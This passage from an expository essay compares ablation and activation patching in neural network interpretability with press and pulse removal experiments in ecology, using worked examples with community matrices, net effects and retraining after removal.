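Patching measures the difference between a component's levels on two inputs, while ablation measures its level on one of them. If the weight is 1 and the levels are 1.2 on A and 0.2 on B, patching A's level into B raises the score by 1.0, and ablating the component on B lowers it by 0.2. The effects differ fivefold in size and have opposite signs. On the dose scale, patching is −1 and ablation is +1.4.

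Ablation can also have a larger effect than patching. If a component's level is 5.2 on A and 5.0 on B, patching changes the score by only 0.2, but ablation changes it by 5.0. The component hardly helps the network tell A from B, although removing it shifts the score a great deal. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Khemais also constructs a case that looks just like self-repair. In its smallest version, a network has two components, each with a weight of 1 and a level of 1 on input A and −½ on input B. The score is the sum of their weighted levels, so it is 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component from A into B raises the score on B from −1 to ½, which flips the answer. Ablating either component on B raises the score only to −½, so the answer stays the same.

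The patch moved the score by 1.5 and the ablation moved it by only 0.5, while the other component's output stayed at −0.5 throughout. A researcher who expected the two changes to match could wrongly conclude that the other component had made up the missing 1.0. Recording that component's output before and after the ablation would test this, because an unchanged output means that it did not compensate.

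Khemais's ablations edit the network's weights, while patching overwrites an output during a run, but this difference does not cause the disagreement. Khemais proves that removing part of a single component's output has the same effect whether a researcher edits the component's output weights or overwrites the output directly. In tests on five small transformers, the two methods never differed by more than eight millionths of a logit.

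The disagreement between patching and ablation also appeared in a trained network. Khemais trained small transformers on a memory task in which the input lists key-value pairs, followed by a query for one key's value. A marker indicates whether the query shows the key itself or a stand-in, which the network has to translate back by a fixed rule. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP from one format to the other changed the answer in 85 percent of test pairs. On the median pair, the patch moved the network's output slightly past its value on the other input. Yet after Khemais ablated the weights that produce this MLP output, the network still answered 57 percent of the stand-in queries correctly. Nearly all of its wrong answers came from treating the stand-in as the actual key, so the ablation had damaged the translation but not the lookup.

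This result fits the equations, but it concerns one component of one small network. The equations also assume that the other components' outputs stay the same, whereas later layers in a real transformer can respond to a change in the first layer. Some of the gap may therefore be real compensation. When Khemais tried 39 ablations on the trained transformers, the simplified model predicted the answers less accurately as the remaining components' responses shifted the score more.

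### Removing a shared path along with the part

Sometimes a removal takes out more than the researcher intended, as a fence against deer may also keep out rabbits. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found a case of this in networks that label every position of a long sequence. In the main task, the sequence was a simulated stretch of chromosome, 4,096 positions long, made of segments from two populations, and the network had to label each position with the population it came from.

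Tian used convolutional networks, in which each layer computes its output from a window of nearby positions. The full network had nine blocks of layers. The first block's output could depend on nine positions, and the last block's on 2,049. To find out how much the additional positions help, a researcher might remove the other eight blocks from a trained network and measure the loss of accuracy.

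But each block also contained normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a network within a steady range. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation:

normalised value = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

If the layer calculates the mean over the whole sequence, every output depends on every position, however narrow the windows are. A single distant position has only about 3/100,000 of the influence that a position has on its own output, but all the other positions together have as much influence as the position itself. Adding 1 to every value in the sequence also raises the mean by 1, so the normalised values stay the same, which means the combined effect of the other values exactly cancels the position's own effect. A researcher who changed one position at a time could easily miss this path.

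The mean also roughly indicates how much of the sequence comes from each population. That is very useful when the segments are long, and in Tian's main experiments most sequences came entirely from one population. On the easiest version of the task, a network with only the first block got 96.3 percent of positions right when it normalised over the whole sequence, but only 72.3 percent when it normalised each position separately.

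Tian then compared two ways of measuring what the eight long-range blocks contribute. Removing them from a trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, 8.3 times the 4.2-point loss from training a network without them from the start. On sequences assembled from real human chromosomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

Some gap is to be expected, because a network trained without the blocks can adapt to their absence. Tian tested whether normalisation explained the rest by changing only the normalisation and keeping the task, architecture, data and random seeds the same. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points at one level of difficulty.

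| Normalisation | Uses the whole sequence when labelling? | Loss from ablation | Loss from training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch | No | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Batch normalisation averages along the sequence during training but uses fixed values when the trained network is run, so it then carries no information between positions. The ratio with batch normalisation was close to those of the networks that never averaged along the sequence. This is strong evidence that the large gap depends on normalisation carrying information between positions.

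Tian concludes that ablating the long-range blocks also cuts part of this path, so the loss attributed to those blocks includes the effect of cutting it. The figures leave some room for another explanation, that the network fails to use the rest of the path because its remaining weights had learned to work with all nine blocks. The loss from ablation was about the same in all five rows, and the ratio rose because networks trained without the blocks did much better when they could normalise over the whole sequence. The first block also keeps its own normalisation after the ablation, so some information about the whole sequence still gets through. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Either way, the ablation correctly measured how much that trained network lost, but not how much accuracy depends on being able to see 2,049 positions.

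Ablating trained networks and training networks without the same blocks also led to different conclusions about task difficulty. In a milder test, Tian removed only the blocks with the widest spacing between the positions they read, and made the task harder by making the two populations more alike. After ablation, networks kept 79 percent of their above-chance accuracy on the easiest version and 28 percent on the hardest, which suggests that harder tasks rely much more on information from widely spaced positions. For networks trained without those blocks, the share fell only from 97 to 90 percent.

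Tian recommends repeating such a test with normalisation that treats each position separately, which takes one extra training run. If the conclusion changes, the original ablation measured more than the blocks' longer view. The exact ratios are uncertain, since each is based on three training runs, and the mean becomes less informative as segments get shorter. Transformers normally normalise each token separately, so most language models don't have this path between positions.

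## Press and pulse: how the length of a removal changes what it measures

A network trained without some of its blocks, as some of Tian's were, has all of training to learn another way of doing the task. An ablated network is tested immediately, with weights that were trained alongside the missing part. Ecological communities also need time to respond to a removal. On the stretch of Mukkaw Bay that Paine cleared of starfish, acorn barnacles were spreading in September but losing ground by the following June. An ecologist who stopped counting in September would have concluded that starfish keep acorn barnacles down, while one who first visited in June might have concluded the opposite.

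### Brief and lasting disturbances

Bender, Case and Gilpin (1984), in *Perturbation experiments in community ecology*, distinguished two kinds of experiment by how long the ecologist keeps up the disturbance. In a pulse, the ecologist changes the numbers of one or more species almost instantly and then watches the community return to its old equilibrium. A press maintains the change, often by eliminating a species altogether, until the other species settle at new levels. Paine's removals were presses, though in the first, at Mukkaw Bay, he stopped counting before the other species had settled.

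According to Bender and colleagues, a pulse provides information only about direct interactions, whereas a press mixes these with indirect effects that pass through other species, because indirect effects take time. Just after an ecologist removes some predators, there are as many mussels as before, so any change in how fast the barnacles grow must come from the loss of the predators. A year later there may be many more mussels, and the barnacles are responding to them too.

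### The community matrix

Ecologists collect the direct effects in a table called the community matrix, written A. Each entry is the change in the growth rate of the row's species when the column's species becomes slightly more abundant and all others stay the same. The diagonal entries describe each species' effect on its own growth. They are usually negative because crowded animals or plants grow more slowly. Giordano and Altafini (2017) explain in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* that A is the Jacobian, or table of derivatives, of the growth equations at equilibrium.

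The name has caused some confusion because ecologists have used it for matrices with different interpretations, as Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations*. One common alternative records the effect on the responding species' growth per individual. Multiplying this by the number of individuals gives the effect on the whole population, as Berlow and colleagues explain, so an effect that is weak per individual can still be large if the responding species is abundant. Here A always refers to whole populations.

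Let n be the list of differences between each species' present abundance and its equilibrium. Close to equilibrium,

dn/dt = A n

Immediately after a pulse adds one unit of a single species, every other entry in n is still zero. The growth rates at that moment are therefore the entries in that species' column of A, so the ecologist can measure its direct effects.

For a press, the ecologist adds or removes individuals at a steady rate u:

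dn/dt = A n + u

The community settles when growth stops, which means that 0 = A n + u. Solving for n gives

n = −A⁻¹ u

where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, the matrix that undoes multiplication by A. With only one species, this is ordinary division. Suppose each extra animal lowers the growth rate of its population by 2 per year, so A is −2. If an ecologist adds one animal a year, the population settles ½ above its old level, because at that point crowding removes animals as fast as the ecologist adds them.

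With several species, each entry of −A⁻¹ is a net effect, which Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, describe as the direct effect of one species on another plus every indirect effect along the chains that connect them. An entry can be large even where the matching entry of A is zero, because two species that never meet may share a competitor or a predator. Giordano and Altafini state that the formula requires a small press and a stable equilibrium, one to which the community returns after a slight disturbance.

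### Predators, mussels and barnacles

This example uses invented numbers for a simplified shore with predators, mussels and barnacles. Each extra unit of predators lowers the mussels' growth rate by 1 and the barnacles' by 0.2. Each extra unit of mussels lowers the barnacles' growth rate by 0.8, and each extra unit of any species lowers that species' own growth rate by 1. The predators come from elsewhere, so their numbers do not depend on the other two species.

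| Species responding | Effect of predators | Effect of mussels | Effect of barnacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mussels | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Barnacles | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |

Suppose an ecologist removes one unit of predators and keeps them at that lower level. If m and b are the changes in mussels and barnacles since the start,

dm/dt = 1 − m

db/dt = 0.2 − 0.8m − b

At first both m and b are zero, so the barnacles grow at a rate of 0.2. They grow because fewer predators are eating them. But the mussels grow five times as fast and take space from the barnacles. The mussels stop growing when m reaches 1. The barnacles then settle at b = 0.2 − 0.8, which is 0.6 below their old level.

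| Time since the press began | Mussels | Barnacles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| 0.55 | +0.42 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.63 | −0.08 |
| 2 | +0.86 | −0.30 |
| 5 | +0.99 | −0.57 |
| Settled | +1.00 | −0.60 |

An ecologist who measured the barnacles' growth on the first day would correctly conclude that predators harm barnacles directly, and one who counted the barnacles at the end would correctly conclude that they do better overall with predators on the shore. The two ecologists would disagree only if both called their result "the effect of predators on barnacles". An ecologist who counted at time 0.55 would see no effect.

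The same two results appear in the matrices, where the effect of predators on barnacles is −0.2 in A and +0.6 in −A⁻¹. Montoya and colleagues describe the same reversal for a predator that eats two competing species and prefers the stronger competitor, as *Pisaster* does with mussels.

A pulse avoids the problem only if the ecologist measures the response early enough. Suppose the ecologist removes one unit of predators once and their numbers then recover, closing the gap at a rate of 1. The barnacles first increase at a rate of 0.2, as they did under the press, but from time 0.5 they are below their old level because the mussels have spread, and they return to it only gradually. An ecologist who waited until time 1 would again find fewer barnacles than before and could mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. To use the later counts, the ecologist has to fit equations for all the species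 to the whole recovery.

Effects are hard to detect early because very little has changed yet. In the example, the barnacles never rise more than about 0.02 above their old level, and natural variation between plots could easily hide a change that small. Berlow and colleagues note that the effect of a small pulse, such as the removal of a single individual, is unlikely to be statistically detectable in most field situations. A press produces a larger change, which is easier to detect but harder to interpret.

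How long a press has to last depends on the slowest process in the community. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics*, Rockow (2021) explains that the dominant eigenvalue of the community matrix reflects the slowest rate at which the community returns to its earlier state. All the rates in the example are 1, so the barnacles are close to their final level by time 5. If the slowest rate were 0.1 per year, about 37 percent of a disturbance that fades at that rate would remain after ten years. We can't tell from Paine's five-year figure for the mussels' advance at Mukkaw Bay whether they had finished advancing.

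### Missing and lumped species

In principle, an ecologist can recover the direct effects from presses. If R is the matrix of settled responses to a steady input of each species in turn, then R = −A⁻¹, so inverting R gives −A. Bender and colleagues developed methods for estimating interactions from both presses and pulses, but they urged particular caution with presses when ecologists lump some species together or leave others out.

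Suppose an ecologist on the shore counts only predators and barnacles. When the predators are held one unit lower, the barnacle population levels off 0.6 lower. If these were the only two species, the simplest explanation would be that each unit of predators directly raises the barnacles' growth rate by 0.6. The true direct effect is −0.2, so the estimate is three times the true size and has the wrong sign. The error comes from leaving out the mussels, so more plots or more careful barnacle counts would not fix it.

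If the ecologist instead counts mussels and barnacles together as "prey", the press raises the total by 0.4, since the mussels gain 1 and the barnacles lose 0.6. Predators then appear to reduce their prey moderately. This is true of the total, but the total doesn't show the large gain in mussels or the large loss in barnacles.

The pulse is less vulnerable to these errors. The mussels have not changed yet on the first day, so the barnacles grow at 0.2 whether or not the experimenter counts mussels. Leaving the mussels out does not reverse the sign, but lumping still hides the difference between the two species.

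Ecologists almost always leave some species out of their studies. In *Redefining the community*, Dodds and Nelson (2006) searched for studies that had measured every direct interaction in a group of species. Most covered three or four species, and the largest covered seven. Even seven species have 42 possible direct interactions and 13,650 possible indirect chains that include no species twice. Dodds and Nelson cite Bender and colleagues' finding that omitting a species can greatly change estimates from the inverse matrix, in some cases even when that species does not interact very strongly with those in the study.

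Including every species is also not enough if the measurements are rough. Barabás and Allesina (2017), in *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths*, note that a community of 100 species with a tenth of the possible links has 1,000 interactions to measure, and that small errors in the matrix can reverse the predicted direction of a response.

Bender and colleagues also reviewed attempts to estimate interactions from natural variation in numbers, and called the problems with such studies "formidable". The problems with experiments are therefore not a reason for ecologists to rely on natural variation instead.

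### Three different presses

Novak, Yeakel and colleagues distinguish a press (sustained pressure) on a species' growth rate from a press on its abundance, and also discuss a separate Removal matrix. Taking 100 starfish off a shore every month is a press on growth rate. Taking off as many as necessary to keep the population at half its original size is a press on abundance. Taking all of them off, as Paine did, is a removal.

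The formula n = −A⁻¹ u describes a press on the growth rate. Barabás and Allesina similarly say that the inverse matrix gives the responses to a change in the environment, such as a colder sea that slows a species' growth, and not to a change in abundance. The distinction didn't matter in the shore example because the predators' numbers did not depend on their food, so removing predators at a steady rate of 1 had the same effect as holding them one unit lower.

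If more mussels allow more predators to live on the shore, the two presses give different results. Suppose each extra unit of mussels raises the predators' growth rate by 0.5. When the ecologist removes predators at a rate of 1, the mussels increase, which partly replenishes the predators. The predators settle only ⅔ of a unit below their old level, and the barnacles settle 0.4 below theirs. Holding the predators a full unit lower would still leave the barnacles 0.6 lower. Dividing the change in barnacles by the change in predators gives 0.6 in both cases, so an ecologist who records both changes can convert one result into the other.

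The formula can fail when a species is removed completely. If the shore had 5 units of predators, removing them all would lower the barnacles by 3 units, according to the equations. But if there were only 2 units of barnacles to begin with, they would die out, and the equations for the original three species would no longer apply. For this reason, Berlow and colleagues warn that the coefficients of the community matrix, which are defined by tiny changes, may not predict the effect of adding or removing a whole species.

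A study of annual plants provides some evidence that this matters in practice. *Strong responses from weakly interacting species* fitted models of competition to a community with several species. The models passed the standard diagnostic tests and gave interaction strengths that seemed sensible, but they consistently underestimated the responses to removing competitors in the experiment. This suggests that estimates from an intact community can seem sensible and still predict poorly what happens when a species disappears.

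Networks have a similar problem. To save time, researchers sometimes estimate the effect of an ablation from a derivative, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a component. Suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative and otherwise passes its input on unchanged. If its input is −1, a tiny change has no effect on its output, so the derivative is zero. But if ablating an earlier head raises the input by 3, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2.

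### Four ways to remove a component

In a single run, each layer of a network computes its output once, in order, so a researcher who ablates a head can't wait for the rest of the network to settle into an equilibrium. The researcher can still distinguish direct from net effects, but the distinction depends on which components they allow to respond.

We can use the numbers from the shore to describe a network too. Suppose an early head outputs 1. This lowers the output of a later MLP by 1 and directly lowers the logit for "Paris" by 0.2. Each unit of the MLP's output lowers the same logit by 0.8.

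The researcher can ablate the head and freeze the later components. To do this, the researcher first runs the model intact and records what every later component writes to the residual stream. In a second run, the researcher sets the head's output to zero and overwrites each later output with its recorded value. The MLP writes what it wrote before, and the logit for "Paris" rises by 0.2, which is the head's direct effect. Calculating the head's direct contribution to the logit gives the same number, provided the final rescaling also stays fixed.

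If the researcher instead lets the later components recompute, the MLP's output rises by 1 when the head's output is removed. Removing the head's output raises the logit by 0.2 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through the MLP, so the logit falls by 0.6. Most ablation studies use this design, which measures a net effect.

Freezing resembles a reading taken just after a pulse, and recomputing resembles the settled result of a press. In a linear network, where every effect is proportional to its cause, the mathematics is the same. Let W be the table of direct effects between components, x the list of changes in their outputs, and u the change that the researcher makes. Then

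x = W x + u, so x = (I − W)⁻¹ u

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. On the shore, every species limits its own growth at a rate of 1, so A = W − I and −A⁻¹ is exactly (I − W)⁻¹. A single run of the network adds up the same direct and indirect paths that the community takes years to work through. Real transformers are not linear, so W changes with the input and with the size of the ablation.

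The labels are also misleading because a pulse and a press differ in how long the disturbance lasts, while an ablation lasts equally long whether or not the later components are frozen. Nothing recovers after the frozen ablation, either. Freezing the later components is like holding every other species at its old abundance, which an ecologist can rarely do. It may also put the network in a state that never occurs normally, because the MLP's output is still the one it produced with the head present.

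Time does matter when a language model writes a long answer, because the model runs once for every token. Suppose a researcher ablates the head for one token only, and the model writes "Rome" instead of "Paris". After the head is restored, "Rome" is still in the input to later runs, and the model may go on to describe the Colosseum. The ablation is brief, like a pulse, but its effect persists because the model's output has become part of its input. An ablation held for the whole answer is more like a press, although the text may not reach anything like an equilibrium.

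In the third design, the researcher edits the weights permanently, for example by setting a head's output weights to zero. This resembles a press in that the head never comes back, but the other weights do not adjust to its absence, however long the network runs. On a single input, removing the head this way gives the same result as overwriting its output with zero, as Khemais proved for a single component. The practical difference is that the edit applies to every input, so the researcher can measure damage on tasks that were not part of the original test.

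The fourth design is to retrain the network after the removal. The remaining weights can then change, and the length of training affects the result, much as the length of a press does.

| Design | What can respond | What the result measures | Closest ecological equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate and freeze later components | Nothing | Direct effect | Growth rates just after a pulse |
| Ablate and let later components recompute | Later outputs, but no weights | Net effect in the existing network | Settled response to a press |
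| Edit the weights permanently | Later outputs, on every input | The same net effect, on any input tested | None, since a longer wait changes nothing |
| Retrain after removal | The remaining weights | How well training can replace the component | A long press |

Retraining is in one sense the closest of the four to a press, because the rest of the system changes over time. But training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, so if a researcher measures damage as errors on the same task, longer retraining will usually reduce it. A longer press can make the measured damage larger or smaller. Mussels do not grow in order to restore the number of species on a shore, and at Mukkaw Bay their growth reduced it.

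### Training after a removal

Tian notes that researchers use "ablation" for two procedures. In interpretability research, it usually means removing a component from a trained network and testing what is left. In papers that propose new network designs, it often means training the reduced design from scratch. A reader who compares results from the two may be comparing the damage to one network with the difference between two networks.

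Well before Tian's experiments, researchers had seen that the choice could change conclusions. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues studied it for attribution methods, which estimate how much a network relied on each feature of an input, such as each pixel of an image. One test of such a method is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls. But a network that has never seen images with blank patches may fail because the patches are unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the network on the altered images before testing it. Tian recounts that retraining overturned the ranking of the attribution methods.

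Retraining a network on the altered images makes them familiar to it, but also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears, and the training images also show their noses. If a researcher blanks out the ears and retrains the network, it can learn to use the noses and regain its accuracy. The ears would then seem unimportant, even though the original network relied on them completely.

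In 2019, Liu and colleagues examined structured pruning, in which engineers remove whole groups of weights from a trained network to make it smaller and then train it a little more. They found that a network of the same smaller design, trained from scratch, could perform as well as the pruned one, so the pruned network's performance did not depend on the weights it kept from the larger network. That performance also does not show that the removed groups were unused before pruning, since the extra training could have adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for the loss.

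In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez looked more directly at whether language models recover what they lose. They pruned neurons that represented particular concepts, retrained the models, and tracked where the concepts appeared. The models quickly regained performance. Concepts from later layers moved to earlier ones, and neurons that already represented similar meanings took on the removed concepts. A single neuron could then represent both old and new concepts.

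The pruning removed concepts that the models were using, and the models relearned them in other neurons during retraining. A researcher who looked only at the retrained models might wrongly call the pruned neurons unimportant.

Tian's 2026 experiments show that retraining does not always make up for a removal. When each position was normalised separately, training without the long-range blocks from the start avoided only about 14 percent of the loss that ablation caused. With one kind of normalisation over the whole sequence, it avoided about 90 percent, although part of that gap may come from the ablation cutting a shared path. Ablation caused nearly the same loss in both cases, so a researcher could not have used that loss to predict which blocks would be easy to replace.

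### Replaceable components may still be in use

In the invented system with parts A to D, D makes up all but 5 of A's output when A stops. Suppose the researcher then retrains the system, and B learns to supply the remaining 5. The loss from removing A is now zero, even though A supplied half the system's output on every run before it was removed. Retraining changed B, so what B does now is not evidence of what A did earlier.

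The loss after retraining depends on what the other components can learn, how much training they get and what data they learn from. None of these is a fact about how the original network used the missing component. The network may rely heavily on one component for a task the others can easily learn, such as recognising a common phrase. It may rely only slightly on another for a task the others can't learn because they receive no information from the relevant part of the text. Ranking components by the loss after retraining would put the second above the first.

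The opposite error is also possible if a component helps a network early in training but is no longer used by the end. Removing it from the finished network would do no damage, but training without it from the start could produce a worse network. An engineer choosing a design would therefore want to keep the component, although a researcher could leave it out of an explanation of how the finished network answers a question.

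For some purposes, a researcher needs to know how replaceable a component is. If a developer prunes neurons to remove a dangerous ability, the model's safety depends on how easily someone could restore that ability with further training. The results of Lo and colleagues count against relying on pruning for this. An engineer who wants a smaller model also needs to know whether the remaining parts can take over the work of the removed ones, but not whether the removed parts were in use.

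A researcher can also learn about use by testing the network both before and after retraining. Suppose ablating a component lowers accuracy by 20 points, and further training reduces the deficit to 12 points after 100 steps and 1 point after 10,000. The initial drop shows that the original network depended on the component, and the later figures show how quickly the rest could learn to do without it. The researcher should also give an intact copy the same additional training, since that training might improve accuracy even without ablation. If the intact copy gained 3 points over the 10,000 steps, the retrained network would be 4 points behind it, though only 1 point below the original accuracy.

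## Indirect effects: when the net result hides or reverses the direct one

Most ablations measure net effects, as do sustained removals (press experiments) once the community has settled. On the invented shore, predators benefit barnacles by 0.6 overall, because they help barnacles more by suppressing mussels than they harm them directly (0.2). Real communities and networks have far more paths between any two parts, and a removal measures only the sum of the effects along those paths.

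### How paths combine

The effect along a chain is the product of the effects at each link. Predators lower the mussels by 1, and each unit of mussels lowers the barnacles by 0.8, so the chain contributes (−1) × (−0.8), or +0.8. A chain helps the last species if it has an even number of harmful links and harms it if the number is odd.

Several paths can push in the same direction. Montoya and colleagues describe a predator that harms a smaller predator both by eating it and by eating its prey. Paths can also cancel. If predators on the invented shore directly lowered the barnacles by 0.8 instead of 0.2, the two paths would add up to zero. Removing a unit of predators would then leave the barnacles at their old level in the long run, even though the predators had been eating them all along.

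Some chains lead back to the species they started from. In the version of the shore where mussels feed the predators, removing predators at a rate of 1 first lowers them by 1. The mussels then increase, which adds back 0.5 predators. These eat some of the extra mussels, which costs the predators 0.25, and so on:

−1 + 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 − … = −⅔

The inverse matrix gave the same ⅔ of a unit. The series converges because each trip round the loop has half the effect of the one before.

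### Why rough measurements are not enough

An ecologist who knew every direct effect exactly could calculate the net effects of a small press. In *The indeterminacy of ecological interactions as perceived through perturbation experiments* (1988), Peter Yodzis found that when ecologists know the direct effects only to within an order of magnitude, the long-term outcomes of presses are highly indeterminate. Ecologists can't reliably tell whether a species will increase or decrease, or which interactions have the largest effects. Yodzis also warned that short-term observations of a press are no use for estimating its long-term impact.

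*Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (Koslicki and Novak, 2018) describes the method that grew out of his work. Researchers assume they know which species interact and roughly how strongly. They vary the strengths at random within chosen limits, invert each matrix, and count how often the predicted responses keep the same sign. *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs* (Iles and Novak, 2016) reports that the success rate in earlier analyses, including Yodzis's, fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

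This can happen with only three links, as on the invented shore. Suppose an ecologist correctly estimates their sizes as 0.2, 1 and 0.8, but knows only that each true value could be up to three times larger or smaller. If the direct effect is as large as possible and both links through the mussels are as small as possible, the net effect of predators on barnacles is −0.6 + 0.09, or about −0.5. At the opposite extreme, it is −0.07 + 7.2, or about +7.1. The best estimate is still +0.6, but the ecologist can't rule out that predators harm barnacles overall. Errors also multiply along a chain, so the estimated effect of a five-link chain could be wrong by a factor of up to 243.

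Koslicki and Novak calculated exactly how one error spreads. Let N be the table of net effects, −A⁻¹, with N(i, j) the net effect of species j on species i. If an ecologist's figure for the direct effect of species l on species k is off by ε, the calculated net effect of j on i becomes

N(i, j) + ε × N(i, k) × N(l, j) ÷ (1 − ε × N(l, k))

They illustrate this with a model of four species, which we can call a plant, a grazer that eats it, a small predator that eats the grazer, and a top predator that eats both the grazer and the small predator. The direct benefit of grazers to the top predator is 0.045. With that value, a steady addition of small predators slightly lowers the top predator's numbers, by 0.12 per unit, because the small predators eat grazers that the top predator would have eaten. Now suppose an ecologist underestimates the benefit as 0.005, so that ε is −0.04. The formula gives

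−0.12 + (−0.04 × 9.72 × −10.49) ÷ (1 + 0.04 × 89.81) = +0.77

The ecologist would wrongly predict that adding small predators helps the top predator. The estimate was a ninth of the true value, which is within an order of magnitude, but using it reversed the sign of two of the 16 net effects in the table.

The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. If the top predator eats only the small predator, the four species form a simple chain, and Koslicki and Novak prove that no error in the size of a direct effect can reverse the direction of any predicted response. In their examples, however, error changed the predicted sizes of the responses more in the chain than in the web whose signs could reverse.

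Ecologists could avoid the calculation by measuring net effects directly, pressing each species in turn and counting all the others each time, but few have done so. Dambacher and colleagues, writing in *Ecological Modelling*, found only two published cases in natural systems where researchers had used such experiments to work out a community matrix. One was for the food web of an old field, and the other was for a university lawn.

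### Predators that benefit their prey

Montoya and colleagues calculated net effects for nine food webs with unusually complete measurements. One covered 86 species in the Ythan Estuary in Scotland. Another covered 31 common species in an English stream, where researchers had dissected the guts of more than 4,000 predators. The other seven described groups of organisms in soils, from natural prairies to intensive farms. Montoya and colleagues estimated the direct effects from feeding rates or, for the estuary, mainly from the body sizes of predator and prey. They then inverted each matrix of direct effects to get the net effects.

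In about 40 percent of the links between a predator and its prey, the predator's net effect on the prey was positive, the opposite of what one would predict from who eats whom alone. The share ranged from 22 percent in one soil web to 46 percent in another. In seven webs, the reversed links were on average weaker than the others, as expected if indirect effects more easily outweigh a weak direct effect.

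In seven of the nine webs, species with more feeding links had smaller net effects on the rest of the web, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.76. The other two webs, both from soils, showed no such relationship. In those webs, bacteria and fungi made up far more of the biomass and had especially strong interactions. Montoya and colleagues think the effects along the many paths from a well-connected species probably tend to cancel, but say the mechanism is not completely clear. They ruled out weaker direct effects as the explanation, since well-connected species did not consistently have them.

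These results come from a model, with no species actually removed. The model assumes a small press near equilibrium and uses estimates of the direct effects, so Yodzis's result applies to any single reversed link, though errors in individual links may partly cancel in a share calculated over many of them. Montoya and colleagues compare their figure with a 1995 study by Menge, who attributed 40 percent of the changes in experiments on 23 rocky shores to indirect effects. That supports the view that indirect effects are large in the field as well, although Menge's figure is a share of the observed change, while theirs is the share of links that reversed.

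Removing species completely, instead of changing them slightly, could also reverse their ranking. Montoya and colleagues cite studies that delete species from a diagram of feeding links and count how many others lose all their food. In those studies, deleting well-connected species causes many further extinctions. A small change in a species with 20 predators may change little else because its effects along different paths offset one another, but removing it may starve several of those predators.

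### When rough predictions succeed

Later researchers found conditions under which net effects are more predictable than Yodzis's result suggests. Giordano and Altafini prove that the signs of the direct effects determine the signs of all the net effects if the community is stable and every loop between species contains an even number of harmful links. Communities in which species only help one another, such as plants and their pollinators, meet the loop condition. Food webs usually don't, because a predator and its prey form a loop with one harmful link and one helpful one.

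For other communities, they offer a test that uses ranges instead of exact strengths. The ecologist sets a lower and an upper limit for each uncertain effect and calculates the responses for every combination of limits, which takes 1,024 calculations for ten uncertain effects. If a response has the same sign in every combination, it has that sign throughout the ranges. If its sign changes, the current measurements aren't enough to determine it.

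Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, found that even poor estimates of interaction strength gave more certain predictions on average than knowing only the sign of each interaction.

Iles and Novak challenged the view that larger and more connected food webs must be harder to predict. They simulated 5,000 food webs in which body size determined how fast each species fed and grew, then introduced errors of up to a factor of ten. Predictions got worse as the number of species rose, as in earlier work, but improved as a larger share of the possible links existed. In well-connected webs, most interactions were very weak and a few were very strong. Most long chains hardly mattered because the effects along a chain multiply, so four links of 0.1 give only 0.0001. Paths of five links or fewer determined the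 sign of more than 80 percent of net effects, and predictions improved a good deal when just the strongest 5 percent of interactions were known accurately.

This result depends on real interactions having the strengths that body size implies. Iles and Novak acknowledge that predictions for large webs with few connections were only slightly better than a coin toss, and large webs in nature seem to have few connections. They suggest that these webs may seem that way because ecologists have missed many of the weak links.

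*How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) provides a more direct test by modelling a real invasion, the arrival of the peacock bass, a predatory fish, in Gatun Lake in Panama. Using rough figures based on body size, the researchers correctly predicted the direction of change for nine of the 12 species or groups in the web. They were wrong about a tern, a cichlid, and a group of small fish. This result is encouraging for such rough data, but it comes from one lake, and some of the correct predictions were easy, such as the decline of fish that the bass eats. The researchers also found that some measurements matter much more than others. The most valuable in their model webs were the death and feeding rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets.

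### Adding up the paths in a network

In a network that runs from input to output, no chain can return to an earlier component. Let W again be the table of direct effects, with columns for the components that act and rows for those that respond. Multiplying W by itself gives the effects along all chains of two links, W³ gives those along chains of three, and so on. The net effects are

I + W + W² + W³ + …

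In a feed-forward network with n components, no chain can have n links, so Wⁿ is zero and the sum stops. Multiplying the sum by I − W cancels every term except I, so the sum equals (I − W)⁻¹. A community with feedback loops needs an infinite series instead.

Suppose an early head raises the logit for "Paris" by 2 directly. It also raises the output of a later MLP by 1, and each unit of that output lowers the same logit by 2. With the rows and columns in the order head, MLP, logit, the direct effects are

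| Component responding | Effect of head | Effect of MLP | Effect of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The only two-link chain runs from the head through the MLP to the logit and contributes 1 × (−2) = −2. This cancels the direct effect of 2, so the net effect is zero. Ablating the head therefore leaves the logit unchanged if the MLP is allowed to recompute, but lowers it by 2 if the MLP is frozen. The MLP is a counterweight, meaning that it already opposes the head in the intact network.

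Parallel paths are unavoidable in transformers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that because the residual stream carries information past each layer, every component has at least one path around it. The number of paths also grows quickly. If ten components lie between a head and the output and each one affects all later ones, there are 1,024 paths. The inverse sums them without listing them, which makes the calculation manageable but hides which paths opposed each other.

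### Influence scores in attribution graphs

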